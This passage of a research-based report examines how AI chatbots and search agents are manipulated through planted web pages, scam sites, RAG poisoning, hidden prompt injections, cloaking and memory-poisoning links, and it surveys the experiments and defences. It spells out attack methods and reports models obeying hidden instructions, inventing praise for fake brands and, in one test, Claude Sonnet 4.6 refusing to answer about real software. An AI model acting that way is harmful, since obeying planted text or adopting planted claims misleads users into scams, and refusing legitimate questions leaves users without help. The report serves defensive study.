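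Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted also declined to act, because nobody had broken into their systems. Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear every day and that archived copies keep supplying the false numbers after sites delete the originals.

### Whether the criminals were aiming at AI

Gizmodo notes that con artists planted fake support numbers in Google Search for years before chatbots became popular. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes a campaign in ordinary search results that targeted people looking for a number to report a fraud, including customers of Venmo and Cash App. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a New Yorker who searched for Facebook's customer support after someone hacked his account. He reached an impostor who charged him a fee to fix the account.

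A chatbot that searches the web can pick up any of these pages, including ones written without AI in mind. Vigilance argues that Dark Sourcery targets chatbots because its pages use GEO techniques and put emojis and special characters in the phone numbers, which filters miss but language models can still read. But content written for chatbots looks much like content written for search engines, and getting past filters helps with both. Better evidence would be a large set of planted pages that chatbots cite often but that rarely appear in ordinary search results.

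The defenses that would help depend on whether the fake pages target ordinary search or chatbots. If most target ordinary search, removing them from search indexes would protect users of both. Pages written to influence language models might need separate checks.

### One number instead of ten links

Kurir's concern is that a single phone number gives users nothing to compare it with, a point Ray also made about AI answers in general. Users may also never open the planted page, where clumsy text or an odd address might have alerted them. Phone numbers are particularly hard to judge because they don't contain a name, as web addresses do, and few people know what Lufthansa's number should look like.

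This doesn't settle whether chatbots are more dangerous than search engines overall. People are probably more likely to act on a single answer than on a list of results, but a chatbot that filters its sources well could still be safer than a results page full of fake support sites.

A chatbot can also rank a fake page above a real one. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud, describes asking Perplexity for the address of the Wells Fargo login page. The first link was a free Google Sites page imitating the bank, and the real site was further down. Netcraft attributes this to AI rather than search optimisation, but one query isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

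Netcraft later asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, about 50 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. That rate is low, but a person who uses a fake bank login page can lose a lot of money.

### Podqi's shopping test

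Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters, found higher rates when it asked chatbots about shops. The Verge published the results in November 2026. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). The questions included which websites were best for buying the brand, whether the brand shipped internationally and what its regional websites were.

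Podqi used five questions and collected 6,795 answers over two three-day periods in September, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA : 1 fois sur 10, ils vous montrent un site frauduleux*. That is three answers per chatbot for each question about each brand. Podqi then examined the 4,437 websites in the answers, checking things like redirects, security certificates and whether the prices were plausible.

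A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in 9% of answers overall. Podqi couldn't explain the differences. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

However, "risky" doesn't only mean fraudulent. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports 718 risky sites, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367, just over half, were inactive. Podqi includes inactive sites because anyone could buy the address and open a fake shop there, but until then a shopper who follows the link loses only a little time. Some of the suspected fakes imitate a real shop, and others sell counterfeit goods.

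These counts of sites don't show how often each site appeared. A working fake shop could turn up in 50 answers and a dead one in only one. The totals therefore can't show how many answers recommended a working fake shop, which is the figure a shopper would most want to know.

An answer can also contain a warning that has nothing to do with the risky site in it. When asked about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned that copies were common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited a dead site with Birkenstock in its name as a source. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, against 2% for Perplexity. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* wrongly gives the 24% as ChatGPT's share of all the warnings, which was well over half. Leaving out answers with a warning lowers the share of ChatGPT's answers that contained a risky site from 8% to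 about 6%, but hardly changes Perplexity's.

Podqi chose the brands and wrote the questions itself. The brands included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and one of them, Madhappy, is a Podqi client. Between the two rounds, the company also changed the AI model that classified the sites. Its 9% figure therefore can't be read as the rate for ordinary shopping questions.

In July the firm Searchable had published a larger test, with more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers containing web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business, according to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026). Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, but ChatGPT, at 4%, did slightly better than Gemini, at 5%. Further tests are therefore more likely to confirm Perplexity's poor result than Gemini's lead over ChatGPT in the smaller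 test.

Vigilance, Aurascape, Netcraft and Podqi all sell protection of some kind, so they benefit if companies worry about this problem. Their examples are still worth considering because others can check them, but headline totals that depend on what the firm chose to count, such as Podqi's, call for caution.

### Small brands and shops that don't exist

Risky sites appeared about half as often in answers about large brands as in answers about smaller ones. To reach the top of the search results for a large brand, a fake shop has to outrank an official site with thousands of links to it, as well as department stores and reviewers that mention the brand. A small label may have only its own site and a few stockists. Some of the gap may come from the choice of brands, if the smaller ones were also those that counterfeiters copy most. The chatbots gave warnings in only 4 of the 125 risky answers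 about large brands.

The question about international shipping and regional sites led to risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. For about 40 of the brands, the chatbots named risky sites even though the brand had no regional shops. The right answer is that the brand has no French or German shop, but hardly anyone publishes a page saying so. This leaves a data void like the one Germain used for his hot-dog contest, except that people do ask this question. Of the risky sites in these answers, 36% had a country code or region name in their address.

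By contrast, a risky site appeared in only 6% of answers to a plain question about where to buy the brand. Shoppers probably ask this question more often, so the overall rate of 9% may well be too high for typical use. But only one of the 82 affected answers contained a warning.

A data void can also open when a company closes. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it, leaving the brand without an official website. In June, Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT was linking to copies of the retailer's old online shop, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). The fake sites offered discounts of up to 80%, stole payment details and never delivered the orders.

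Ask Silver also found clones of the home-furnishings retailer Dunelm, which is still trading, so the lack of an official site can't be the whole explanation. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. Live search is a simpler explanation, since the Russell & Bromley clones were among the sources of ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index.

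OpenAI said in response to Podqi's study that it was improving its safeguards and welcomed examples from researchers. Google was pleased that Gemini had done best and pointed out that it shows links so users can check its answers. Links help users check a claim about a product, but when users ask where to shop, the link may lead straight to the fake shop. Podqi recommends starting from the brand's main website to find its regional shops, which is sensible but wouldn't have helped Russell & Bromley's customers.

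Perplexity named the wrong site as the official shop of the streetwear brand Stüssy and called it the best place to start for guaranteed authentic items. Perplexity replied that it was consistently the most accurate AI in research tests and had never claimed to be right 100% of the time, but it didn't explain the error.

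## Controlled experiments with planted false pages

Researchers can test how a false page changes a chatbot's answer by planting the page in a test system and asking the same question with and without it. Podqi and Vigilance counted false pages that other people had already put on the web, so they could not tell what a chatbot would have answered without those pages.

For a planted page to mislead someone, the chatbot has to search, the search has to return the page, and the model has to adopt the claim. The chance of a false answer is therefore a product:

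*P*(false answer) = *P*(search) × *P*(page retrieved, given a search) × *P*(claim adopted, given retrieval)

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot searches for 60% of the questions on some subject, that 30% of those searches return the planted page, and that the model repeats the claim half the time it reads the page. Then 9% of the people who ask get the false answer (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09). A researcher who put the page straight into the model's context would also be correct to report 50% for the same system.

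Most of the experiments leave out the first factor because their test systems always or nearly always search. Commercial chatbots search less often. In the audit of mental-health answers described earlier, one OpenAI model ran a web search for only about half of the requests.

Multiplying the retrieval rate from one study by the adoption rate from another is also risky. Suppose that for half of all questions, the false page appears in 90% of searches and the model adopts its claim in 90% of those searches, while for the other half both rates are 10%. Each rate averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true overall rate is 41%. Data voids make this pattern likely because they raise both rates.

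The retrieval and generation conditions described earlier, which correspond to the last two factors, come from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages in a document collection. The system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted text meets the generation condition if the model gives the attacker's answer when that text is the only one in its context. The two conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question would match it perfectly but assert nothing. The researchers therefore wrote each planted text in two parts, one for each condition.

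Researchers added five planted texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset. The simulated attacker couldn't read the collection or try out the model beforehand. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported that planting a single text per question gave better results than earlier attacks.

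A rate of 97% is only possible because the collection accepts any text and the system ranks texts purely by their similarity to the question. A web search engine has to index a page before it can return it, and it may rank the page low or filter it out as spam even if it closely matches the question.

### Getting a false claim into the search results

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured retrieval and adoption separately. Deep-research agents break a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. Because their searches differ from run to run, they might read too widely for any single page to matter.

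Searches for different questions often led to the same few pages, which anyone can add to. Zhang and his co-authors put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites made up of users' posts, mostly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved. For at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for more than one question. OmniThink found the same YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two household cleaning products. The topic with the most overlap was how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service, for which STORM retrieved 48 user-written pages more than once.

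An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that already ranks, which is easier than getting a new page to rank. The researchers simulated this by intercepting the agents' search results. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the snippet of the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often on the topic. If a search didn't return that page, the agent didn't see the added words.

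The altered snippet reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. In those runs, 38% to 51% of the reports named the invented product, or 22% to 37% of reports across all runs. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 38% to 51% as a share of all reports. No report named an invented product when the altered page was missing from the results, so the agents weren't inventing the names themselves.

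Longer pages weakened the effect only a little. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with a promotional paragraph added at the end. When the search returned an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the reports still named the product, even though the paragraph made up less than 4% of everything the agents read.

After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying this there, and they changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues, who cite reporting by the news site 404 Media, don't name the forum. In response, they ran another experiment with 460 questions from people deciding whether to take various substances, most of which US regulators haven't approved. With one address altered, 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%) retrieved the added text, which praised a compound that doesn't exist. The report named the compound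 in 46 of those 99 runs (46.5%), or one in ten of all runs.

Naming the compound isn't quite the same as recommending it, though one report said that some users had switched to it for better energy and recovery, which a reader might take as a recommendation. The 10% may also be too high for supplement questions in general, because the researchers took their questions from Reddit posts, and searches for such questions tend to return Reddit pages. In the main experiment, the altered text never reached any agent asked about the best supplements for weight loss, probably because health authorities' pages dominated those results. The supplement test also used only Co-STORM running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might read the snippet more critically.

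The researchers could see only which pages the commercial agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, and 19 of those citations were to a single video about cancelling Xfinity. OpenAI's Deep Research cited just three such pages among 748 citations. It seems less exposed, but it may have read user-written pages that it didn't cite.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found a similar weakness in ordinary search results for Chinese shopping questions. User-written pages made up 23% of the results but 52% of those ranked first. The first result also had the most influence on the models' answers.

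### What makes a model adopt the claim

Luo and Chen kept retrieval fixed to study adoption alone. They saved ten search results for each of 225 real products in 15 categories, then replaced the most prominent real brand in some of the pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of each page unchanged. Most of the material was in Chinese. The study was prompted partly by CCTV's Apollo-9 broadcast.

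When the researchers altered the top three pages, the 12 models they tested recommended the fake brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of answers. In the controls, none of the 275 answers based on the original pages named a fake brand, and five of the 1,680 answers given without any pages did.

The single page in the paper's title had a smaller effect. When placed first, it got the fake brand into 2% to 27% of answers, depending on the model. But Luo and Chen tested single pages only with six open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) and three product categories: phones and computers, home appliances, and electronic accessories. In the three-page test, models recommended the fake brand least often in these categories. They recommended it 22.8% of the time for phones and computers but 81.7% of the time for restaurants, so a single page might have a considerably larger effect on restaurant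 recommendations.

Models' existing knowledge of the real brands seems to explain much of this difference. Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models for brands without giving them any pages, and measured how far each pair of models agreed. If two models each name five brands and three are the same, they name seven different brands in total, so their agreement is 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with higher agreement had fewer fake recommendations. The correlation was −0.65, which means agreement accounts for about 42% of the variation between categories. The hot-dog page and the Ahrefs conference also fit this pattern.

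The models also embellished what they read. When Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a fake screen protector, both added praise that was in none of the altered pages, such as the claim that technical forums often recommended it. Such answers combine a planted falsehood with a hallucination, and the invented praise makes the falsehood more convincing.

Chen and colleagues studied how the authority of sources and the agreement between them affect whether models adopt planted claims. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with real search results and six times with manipulated ones. Each of the six manipulations was different and replaced either the first result or the first three. The model's first search always returned the planted material. The model could then search again, and unrelated searches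 returned only real pages.

One page that appeared to come from an institution got the attacker's product recommended in 14.2% of cases, averaged over the models. Three apparently independent pages that agreed, such as a review, a forum post and a news story, succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective approach, at 37.2%, was a chain in which a review cited an authoritative-looking source and a forum post cited both, even though the whole chain rested on that one source. None of the 572 answers based on real search results recommended an attacker's product, after the researchers corrected a grading error by the model that judged the answers.

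Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source up to three times made almost no difference. The Apollo-9 demonstration couldn't separate the effect of agreement between pages from the effect of having more pages for the search to find. In this experiment the planted pages were always in the results, so the increase came from apparent agreement itself, at least for this model.

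The evidence on page position is less clear. When Luo and Chen moved their single altered page from first place to anywhere between second and tenth, the models recommended the fake brand in only 1% to 4% of answers. Chen and colleagues moved three agreeing pages from the top of the results to the middle and then the bottom, and got rates of 77%, 64% and 77%. Perhaps a lone page stands out among nine real ones only when it comes first, while three agreeing pages stand out in any position. But the three-page test used one model and only 44 questions per position, so it could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

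### Claims work better than commands

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, promoted real businesses instead of invented ones. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for the best restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza in particular cities, and saved the pages each model found. They then edited one page that mentioned a business the model had ranked low or left out, and gave the model the saved pages again, including the edited one.

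Another copy of Sonnet 5 did the editing. It received the new ranking after each attempt and had up to 20 attempts with each technique. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. With the unedited pages, it came first in none of 160 answers. The researchers then tried each successful edit in ten new conversations, and the business came first in 80.5% of those conversations.

Ordinary-looking claims and ready-made rankings in the visible text succeeded in 10 of 12 trials. Commands in the visible text telling the model what to recommend succeeded in only 2 of 12. Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised such a command and named the page it came from. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, hidden commands succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. A model can learn to distrust a web page that gives it orders, but a page saying that a tour company has excellent reviews looks like the information the user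 asked for.

In one trial, Sonnet 5 ranked the tour company second and presented an invented review score as the company's own claim, saying that the company "markets itself as" top-rated. Two attempts later, the model ranked the company first and stated the score as fact, giving the user no sign that the company was the only source.

The 50% success rate depends on repeated attempts, since only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first. Someone editing a live page would have to wait for a search engine to index each change. They could test changes on saved copies of the pages, as the researchers did, but this would help only if the chatbot later found much the same pages for real users.

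The 124 trials also come from just eight combinations of question and model. The researchers tried all 23 techniques in four of these and succeeded in 43.5% of trials. In the other four they tried only the eight techniques that had done best, and succeeded in 68.8%. The overall rate therefore gives those eight techniques more weight than the rest.

### Why the studies rank the models differently

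The experiments differ so much in what they altered that their success rates can't be compared directly.

| Study | Models | Questions | What the researchers altered | Factors measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | Three agents running GPT-4o-mini | 176 on 11 topics | One search snippet | Retrieval and adoption | 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product |
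| Zhang and colleagues, supplements | One agent running GPT-4o-mini | 460 | One search snippet | Retrieval and adoption | 10% of reports named the invented compound |
| Luo and Chen | 12 | 225 | Three of ten pages | Adoption | 13.3% to 73.8% of answers recommended the fake brand |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 | 44, each with six manipulations | One or three of up to ten results | Adoption | 0% to 31.4% of answers recommended the attacker's product |
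| Caville and colleagues | Two | Four | One page, with up to 20 attempts | Adoption | 50% of trials put the business first |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked in opposite order in the two larger comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in Chen and colleagues' 264 manipulated cases, the best result of the 13 models, but it recommended the fake brand in 49.8% of answers in Luo and Chen's test. Gemini 3 Flash was the most susceptible model in the first comparison, at 31.4%, and the most resistant in the second, at 13.3%.

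The type of planted material may explain Sonnet's results. Chen and colleagues wrote whole new pages, and Sonnet's answers often noted that these might be part of a coordinated campaign, then relied on the real pages. Luo and Chen changed only a brand name in genuine pages, which left much less to detect. When they also tried entirely synthetic pages, 11 of the 12 models recommended more fake brands, while Sonnet 4.6 recommended fewer.

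But the two experiments also differed in language, subject and whether the model could search again, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Until someone does, a ranking of chatbots will apply only to the kind of manipulation used to produce it.

Bigger models weren't reliably safer. In Luo and Chen's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended fake brands about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but Chen and colleagues found Pro more resistant than Flash.

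Extra reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. When Luo and Chen turned it off in two fairly small models, the rates at which the models recommended a fake brand fell by 18 and 9 percentage points. Yet when models identified the brand as fake and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Longer reasoning may help models detect fakes, or it may simply take more words to explain a rejection than to accept the page's claims.

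A model can also avoid false recommendations by rejecting real software along with fake software. Chen and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini about ten add-ons, or "skills", for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Given real search results, Sonnet denied in eight cases that OpenClaw or such skills existed, and it gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly. But when three planted pages recommended an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini told the user to install it in all ten cases, while Sonnet refused every time.

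Counting only outright recommendations can also miss smaller effects. When chatbots read the citation chain but didn't recommend the product, 15% of their answers still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

### What the tested defences cost

Zhang and colleagues' simplest defence was to stop an agent from reading eight large sites made up of users' posts. This removes any text planted on those sites, but also the useful advice there. Co-STORM read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacement pages. Its reports scored 4.26 out of 5 for quality, down from 4.30.

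That looks like a very good trade-off, but the researchers warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. It may barely drop when answers lose, say, first-hand accounts of trying to cancel an internet contract. An attacker could also move to a forum that isn't on the list.

They also tried to detect the planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. This can catch garbled text that an algorithm has optimised to manipulate a retriever. But their planted sentences were more fluent than real Reddit posts, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have removed the real posts first.

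Comparing the finished reports didn't help detect manipulation either. A manipulated report differed less from the clean report on the same question than clean reports on differently worded questions differed from each other. That is unsurprising when the manipulation adds only a sentence or two. A company running a live service also wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

Luo and Chen tested two filters that removed almost all the fake brands. One allowed a recommendation only if the model could have made it without searching. It caught 95% of the fakes but also discarded 68% of the legitimate recommendations, and it prevents the model from recommending anything new that it finds by searching. The other allowed only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages. It caught 90% of the fakes and discarded 63% of the legitimate recommendations. The researchers had altered three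 pages, so an attacker who planted a fourth could have got past this filter.

Moving pages from established publishers to the top of the results and users' posts to the bottom lowered the rate of fake recommendations from 50.4% to 42.1% across six models. The gain was modest, but this reordering discarded nothing and didn't do the damage that the filters did.

Warnings to the model had opposite effects in two of the studies. Chen and colleagues told the models to check the authenticity of sources and to look for two or three independent ones. Attack success rates fell for all three models tested, from 17.4% to 6.1% in the best case. Luo and Chen told their models to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources, but fake recommendations rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

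Luo and Chen think the warning made the models pay attention to a name they would otherwise have ignored. Their setup may also have contributed. Three altered pages named the same brand, so a model looking for agreement would have found it, and it couldn't search for other pages as the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment could. A warning to check sources is probably most useful to a model that can check them.

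### Why researchers simulate the search

All four teams kept their false material off the web. Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to publish false recommendations that could reach real users, and Luo and Chen point out that nobody can reliably take back a page once search engines have indexed it. Simulation also gives better comparisons because the search results stay the same while the researchers change one thing.

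The method works only with systems that let outsiders replace what the model reads. Zhang and colleagues couldn't do this with the deep-research products from OpenAI and Google because the searches run on the companies' own servers. Caville and colleagues used only Anthropic's models because Anthropic's developer tools returned the text of a page and accepted an edited copy as a search result. The researchers found no way to do both with OpenAI's or Google's tools.

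In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put 50 pages about invented products on their own website and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend something from that site. This let them test complete, live commercial systems using pages that ordinary users were unlikely to come across.

In one test, Bing chose between an invented camera and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of cases, and in 59.4% once the page contained a hidden instruction. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%. The researchers also report success with more general questions that didn't name their website. But most of the questions did name it, which largely ensured that the search would find it. Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections, and the companies have since replaced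 the models.

The researchers also tested what happens when several sellers do this at once. With four competing products, each seller gained by manipulating the chatbot regardless of what the others did, yet when more of them did so, they all got fewer recommendations than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives honest companies a reason to want the practice stopped but no reason to be the only one that abstains. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product after reading several manipulated pages.

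The main unknown is how often today's products would retrieve a planted page. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long a planted comment would survive on Reddit before a moderator deleted it, or whether a search engine would index it before then. Companies may also filter or shorten pages in ways that outsiders can't reproduce. Germain's and CCTV's demonstrations got past all these obstacles, but they don't show how often a planted page would do so.

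Google, OpenAI and the other companies could measure how often false pages lead to false answers by adding such pages to a private copy of their search index, running a sample of real users' questions through it, and counting the false answers. They would not have to publish anything. None of these papers describes a company doing so.

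## Hidden instructions in web pages and links

Most of the planted pages in the controlled experiments contained false claims for the model to accept as true. A page can also contain instructions about what the model should answer, in text hidden from human visitors. In December 2024, the Guardian tested both methods on ChatGPT's search tool, which was then available only to paying customers.

### The Guardian's camera page

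Evershed (2024), in *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*, describes a fake website made to look like a camera's product page. The testers gave ChatGPT its address and asked whether the camera was worth buying. With the control version of the page, ChatGPT gave a positive but balanced answer that mentioned features some people might not like. When the testers added hidden instructions to give a favourable review, its answers were always entirely positive, even when the page also had negative reviews. ChatGPT's assessment was also positive when the page contained hidden fake reviews full of praise but no instructions.

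When ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions, it obeyed someone who had no authority to instruct it. Ignoring such instructions wouldn't have protected it from the fake reviews, because in using them it was doing roughly what the user had asked, which was to judge the camera from the page.

The Guardian doesn't say how often it repeated each question, and it describes only one test with fake reviews. The newspaper didn't test the same reviews in plain view, so the result can't show whether hiding them made any difference to ChatGPT. Hiding them matters mainly because people might otherwise notice the suspicious praise and distrust the page. The testers also gave ChatGPT the page's address, so it didn't have to find the page through a search.

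OpenAI didn't answer the Guardian's detailed questions on the record. Jacob Larsen of the security firm CyberCX saw a "high risk" of people building websites to deceive users if OpenAI released the tool to everyone as it was, but he expected the company to have tested for such cases before that release.

### What the page shows and what the model reads

Walsh (2026) recounts in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners were hiding white text on white backgrounds 25 years ago to fool search engines. The trick works on chatbots because the program that pulls the words out of a page's code, called an extractor, usually ignores the styling. The hidden text then reaches the model as ordinary text.

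In September 2026, Saxton (2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*) put six instructions for AI assistants on a fake council page about bin collections. One was visible and five were hidden in different ways. The extractor dropped the two that weren't part of the page's ordinary text, and the other four reached the model along with the collection days.

A web page can also show the user text that the chatbot doesn't see. *Poisoned Typeface* (Paz) describes a page that researchers at the security firm LayerX made with a custom font. Its code contained harmless fan fiction about a video game, but the browser displayed instructions that would have given an attacker control of the visitor's computer. In December 2025 the researchers asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and all of them said it was. Nobody had given the assistants hidden instructions,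 and they may have described the text they received accurately, but their answers were false for the page the user saw. Every company except Microsoft told LayerX that the problem was out of scope because it involved tricking the user.

Google and other search engines demote or remove sites that use hidden text, which makes a chatbot less likely to find those pages through a search. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* reasoned that this should also protect ChatGPT, because it relied partly on Bing's index, but added that a site might get around this by showing ChatGPT's crawler different content.

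### Cloaking

Cloaking means showing an automated reader a different page from the one a person sees. The security company Tenable tested it on ChatGPT at about the same time as the Guardian's investigation. According to Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection*, the researchers' website identified ChatGPT's crawler by technical details in its requests. The site sent the crawler a page containing instructions and sent Bing and human visitors a harmless one, so it could stay in Bing's index.

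In one example from Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), the user didn't have to supply a web address. The researchers made a website about their own team, which they called the LLM Ninjas, and asked ChatGPT about the team. ChatGPT found the site and wrote what its hidden instructions specified. The test was run on the live product and covered the whole process, from an innocent question to a manipulated answer. But the researchers chose obscure subjects with unusual names, which made their pages the obvious ones to find, and they don't report how many attempts failed.

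Cloaking also makes false answers harder to investigate. A reader who checks the cited page finds nothing wrong and may reasonably conclude that the chatbot made the claim up. An investigator would have to request the page the way the chatbot's crawler does, or get a record of what the chatbot received.

Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and sent its full report a week later. OpenAI acknowledged the report on 13 January 2025 and said twice in the following weeks that it would check with the relevant teams. Tenable asked for an update again on 16 March. On 24 March it published its advisory, in which it rated the weakness as medium and said that no solution was yet in place.

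By November 2025, OpenAI had fixed some of the related weaknesses that Tenable reported, but the cloaked page also worked in ChatGPT 5. Neither company appears to have announced a fix for it since. OpenAI may have changed the system without announcing it, so a test from 2025 might no longer succeed.

Tenable found that ChatGPT opens web pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. A malicious page therefore can't get the user's private details directly from SearchGPT. This safeguard does much less to prevent false answers, because ChatGPT still relies on SearchGPT's account of the page and sometimes repeats it unchanged.

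The researchers also got past the separation by making SearchGPT include instructions in its reply. ChatGPT followed them because they were now on its own side of the conversation. This worked even with instructions in a comment under a blog post, so an attacker might use a respected website without its owner's help. The researchers used the same method to make ChatGPT save new entries in its memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes this weakness as unpatched.

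### Links that write to a chatbot's memory

Businesses have found a simpler way to influence a chatbot's memory, using links that open the chatbot with a prompt already filled in. Most large chatbots accept such links. In April 2025 Tenable reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT submitted these prompts automatically, so a user only had to click the link. OpenAI has since added protections against this, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*.

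Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using these links for marketing, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The link behind it contains a prompt for a summary, along with an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

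All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial services, and the most aggressive tried to store whole passages of advertising copy. Free tools produce the "Summarize with AI" buttons, so a company doesn't need technical skill to add one. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok as the targets.

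Unlike an instruction on a web page, a prompt in a link enters the chat as the user's own message, so a model trained to distrust orders from web pages has no obvious reason to refuse it. Someone who likes a recipe site may ask a chatbot to remember it, but in these cases the user has asked only for a summary and probably hasn't read the rest of the link.

A chatbot's memory is the set of notes it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. According to Tenable, ChatGPT adds these notes to the model's standing instructions. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that a poisoned note affects every request that recalls it, for as long as the note exists. An attacker has to get the note into memory only once, whereas a planted page has to rank well in every new search.

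In the earlier example of a planted page, 9% of the people who asked got the false answer, so someone who asked 20 such questions in a year would get 1.8 false answers on average. If a single click instead stored a note that changed a quarter of the answers, the same person would get five false answers, and the company would not have to keep a page at the top of any search results.

Storing a claim in a chatbot's memory can also disguise where it came from. Microsoft demonstrated the technique with a fictitious website called ProductivityHub. According to The Decoder, the resulting memory entry recorded the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice, although the request had come from the company behind the site. A user who found the entry months later might mistake it for a preference they had once expressed, and the chatbot would have no way to tell the difference either.

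Each link affects only the people who click it, so a false page that ranks well can mislead far more people. Search Engine Land points out that the buttons don't change Google's rankings, retrain the model, directly influence AI Overviews or guarantee that ChatGPT will cite the site.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the notes or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. The report opens with a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice. The ProductivityHub demonstration stopped once the note was in memory. To measure the effect on advice, someone would have to ask the same questions many times with and without the note. The effect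 might be small, because an assistant that treats a site as trustworthy still has to select it as relevant to the question.

### Instructions already on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 web archive, for phrases typical of hidden instructions, then checked the matches by hand. It confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources, which scan for servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387.

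Only about a tenth of these, 1,521, were meant to improve someone's reputation, for example by promoting a product or demanding a positive review. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce gibberish. Many others were meant to stop AI systems from copying personal or copyrighted material, or to expose automated visitors. Most were probably aimed at programs that harvest websites, and a person using a chatbot would encounter them only by accident.

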